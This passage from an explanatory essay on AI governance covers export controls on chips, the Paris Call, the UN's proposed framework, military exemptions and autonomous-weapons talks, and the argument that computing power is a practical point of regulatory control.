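| US chip rule, November 19 | Exporters and data centers using covered chips | Get a license before supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms |
| Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen | The United States and China | Nothing in any published text |
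| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | A promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal, November 23 | Addressed to all countries | Nothing until governments negotiate and adopt a framework |

After the talks, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Axios had reported in September that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the game above, such a channel would help each side learn what the other was doing, but it would not penalize a release.

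France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the Paris Call. The Next Web reported in November that it sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported, but he has no power to impose one.

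Agreement may still be possible. Governments have moved from talks to binding treaties before, on nuclear tests and blinding lasers, but that took years, and AI developers may go through several generations of models in that time.

### Military use

Air forces have flown supersonic jets throughout the civil ban, which never applied to them. A fighter's speed can decide whether the pilot survives, and taxpayers cover the fuel. So V is high for an air force, C is a weak obstacle, and the civil ban adds nothing to R.

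Military use did not undermine the limit on passenger travel, because a fighter carries only one or two people and could not serve as an airliner. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate with AI, because an army and an insurance company can use nearly the same model. Defense contracts can give developers money and experience that help them build better commercial models, and an army that buys from commercial developers has a reason to want the frontier to keep advancing.

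Governments have also written the exemption into AI law. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The American chip rule treats advanced AI as a security matter and is meant to keep computing power from a rival state. It does not limit what the American armed forces may use.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo of November 30 calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The plan reorganizes that work and doesn't by itself permit a weapon to choose its own targets. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it neither specifies how much judgment is appropriate nor bans any type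 of weapon.

Talks on international rules are moving more slowly. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text and that governments left open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If both schedules hold, the American command will have been operating for more than a year by the time the experts finish.

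The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the Shenzhen talks that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements from the meeting. Even a written promise would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove the human from a drone's controls without any change visible from outside.

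Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, but both sides in Ukraine have already used drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target when jamming cuts the radio link. A ban on such drones would require armies that rely on them to give up a weapon that works.

### Chips and data centers as a point of control

The best reply to all of this is that advanced AI depends on equipment that only a few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI developers buy. The chips then go into data centers that use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this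 makes computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it.

This argument is strong for large-scale uses. A company needs a great deal of hardware to train a frontier model or serve a hundred million people. Internal use is hard to observe from outside, but it also needs a great deal of hardware once every researcher runs several agents all day. An inspector with access to a developer's data centers could measure how much computing power went to those agents, even if the company kept the results secret. In the two-company game, that raises the chance of catching a violation, so a modest penalty can be enough.

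The threshold in the American rule is weaker against copies that arrive later. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored less than two points higher on Epoch AI's index and took about 6.6 × 10^25, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. A developer who rented 760 H100 chips, roughly the threshold, and ran them at 40% of their peak speed would need about seven months for Kimi K2.5's final training run and about seven years for GPT-5's. The threshold would have stopped the developer from matching the frontier at the time, but not from building something nearly as good with more efficient methods. The calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a final run, which can use more computing power than the run itself.

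Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A government could stop a cloud company from offering a banned model to millions of users, which would often limit the harm, but it could not realistically search for every gaming computer that holds a copy.

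Controls on chips have one advantage over controls on weights. Chips wear out and become outdated, so a country that loses its supply grows weaker over time even if it keeps the chips it has. But a cutoff gives that country a reason to make its own, as China is doing with Huawei's AI chips, and it requires the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan to keep cooperating. If China's chips became good enough, the American government could still inspect data centers at home, but it could no longer limit its main rival's computing power.
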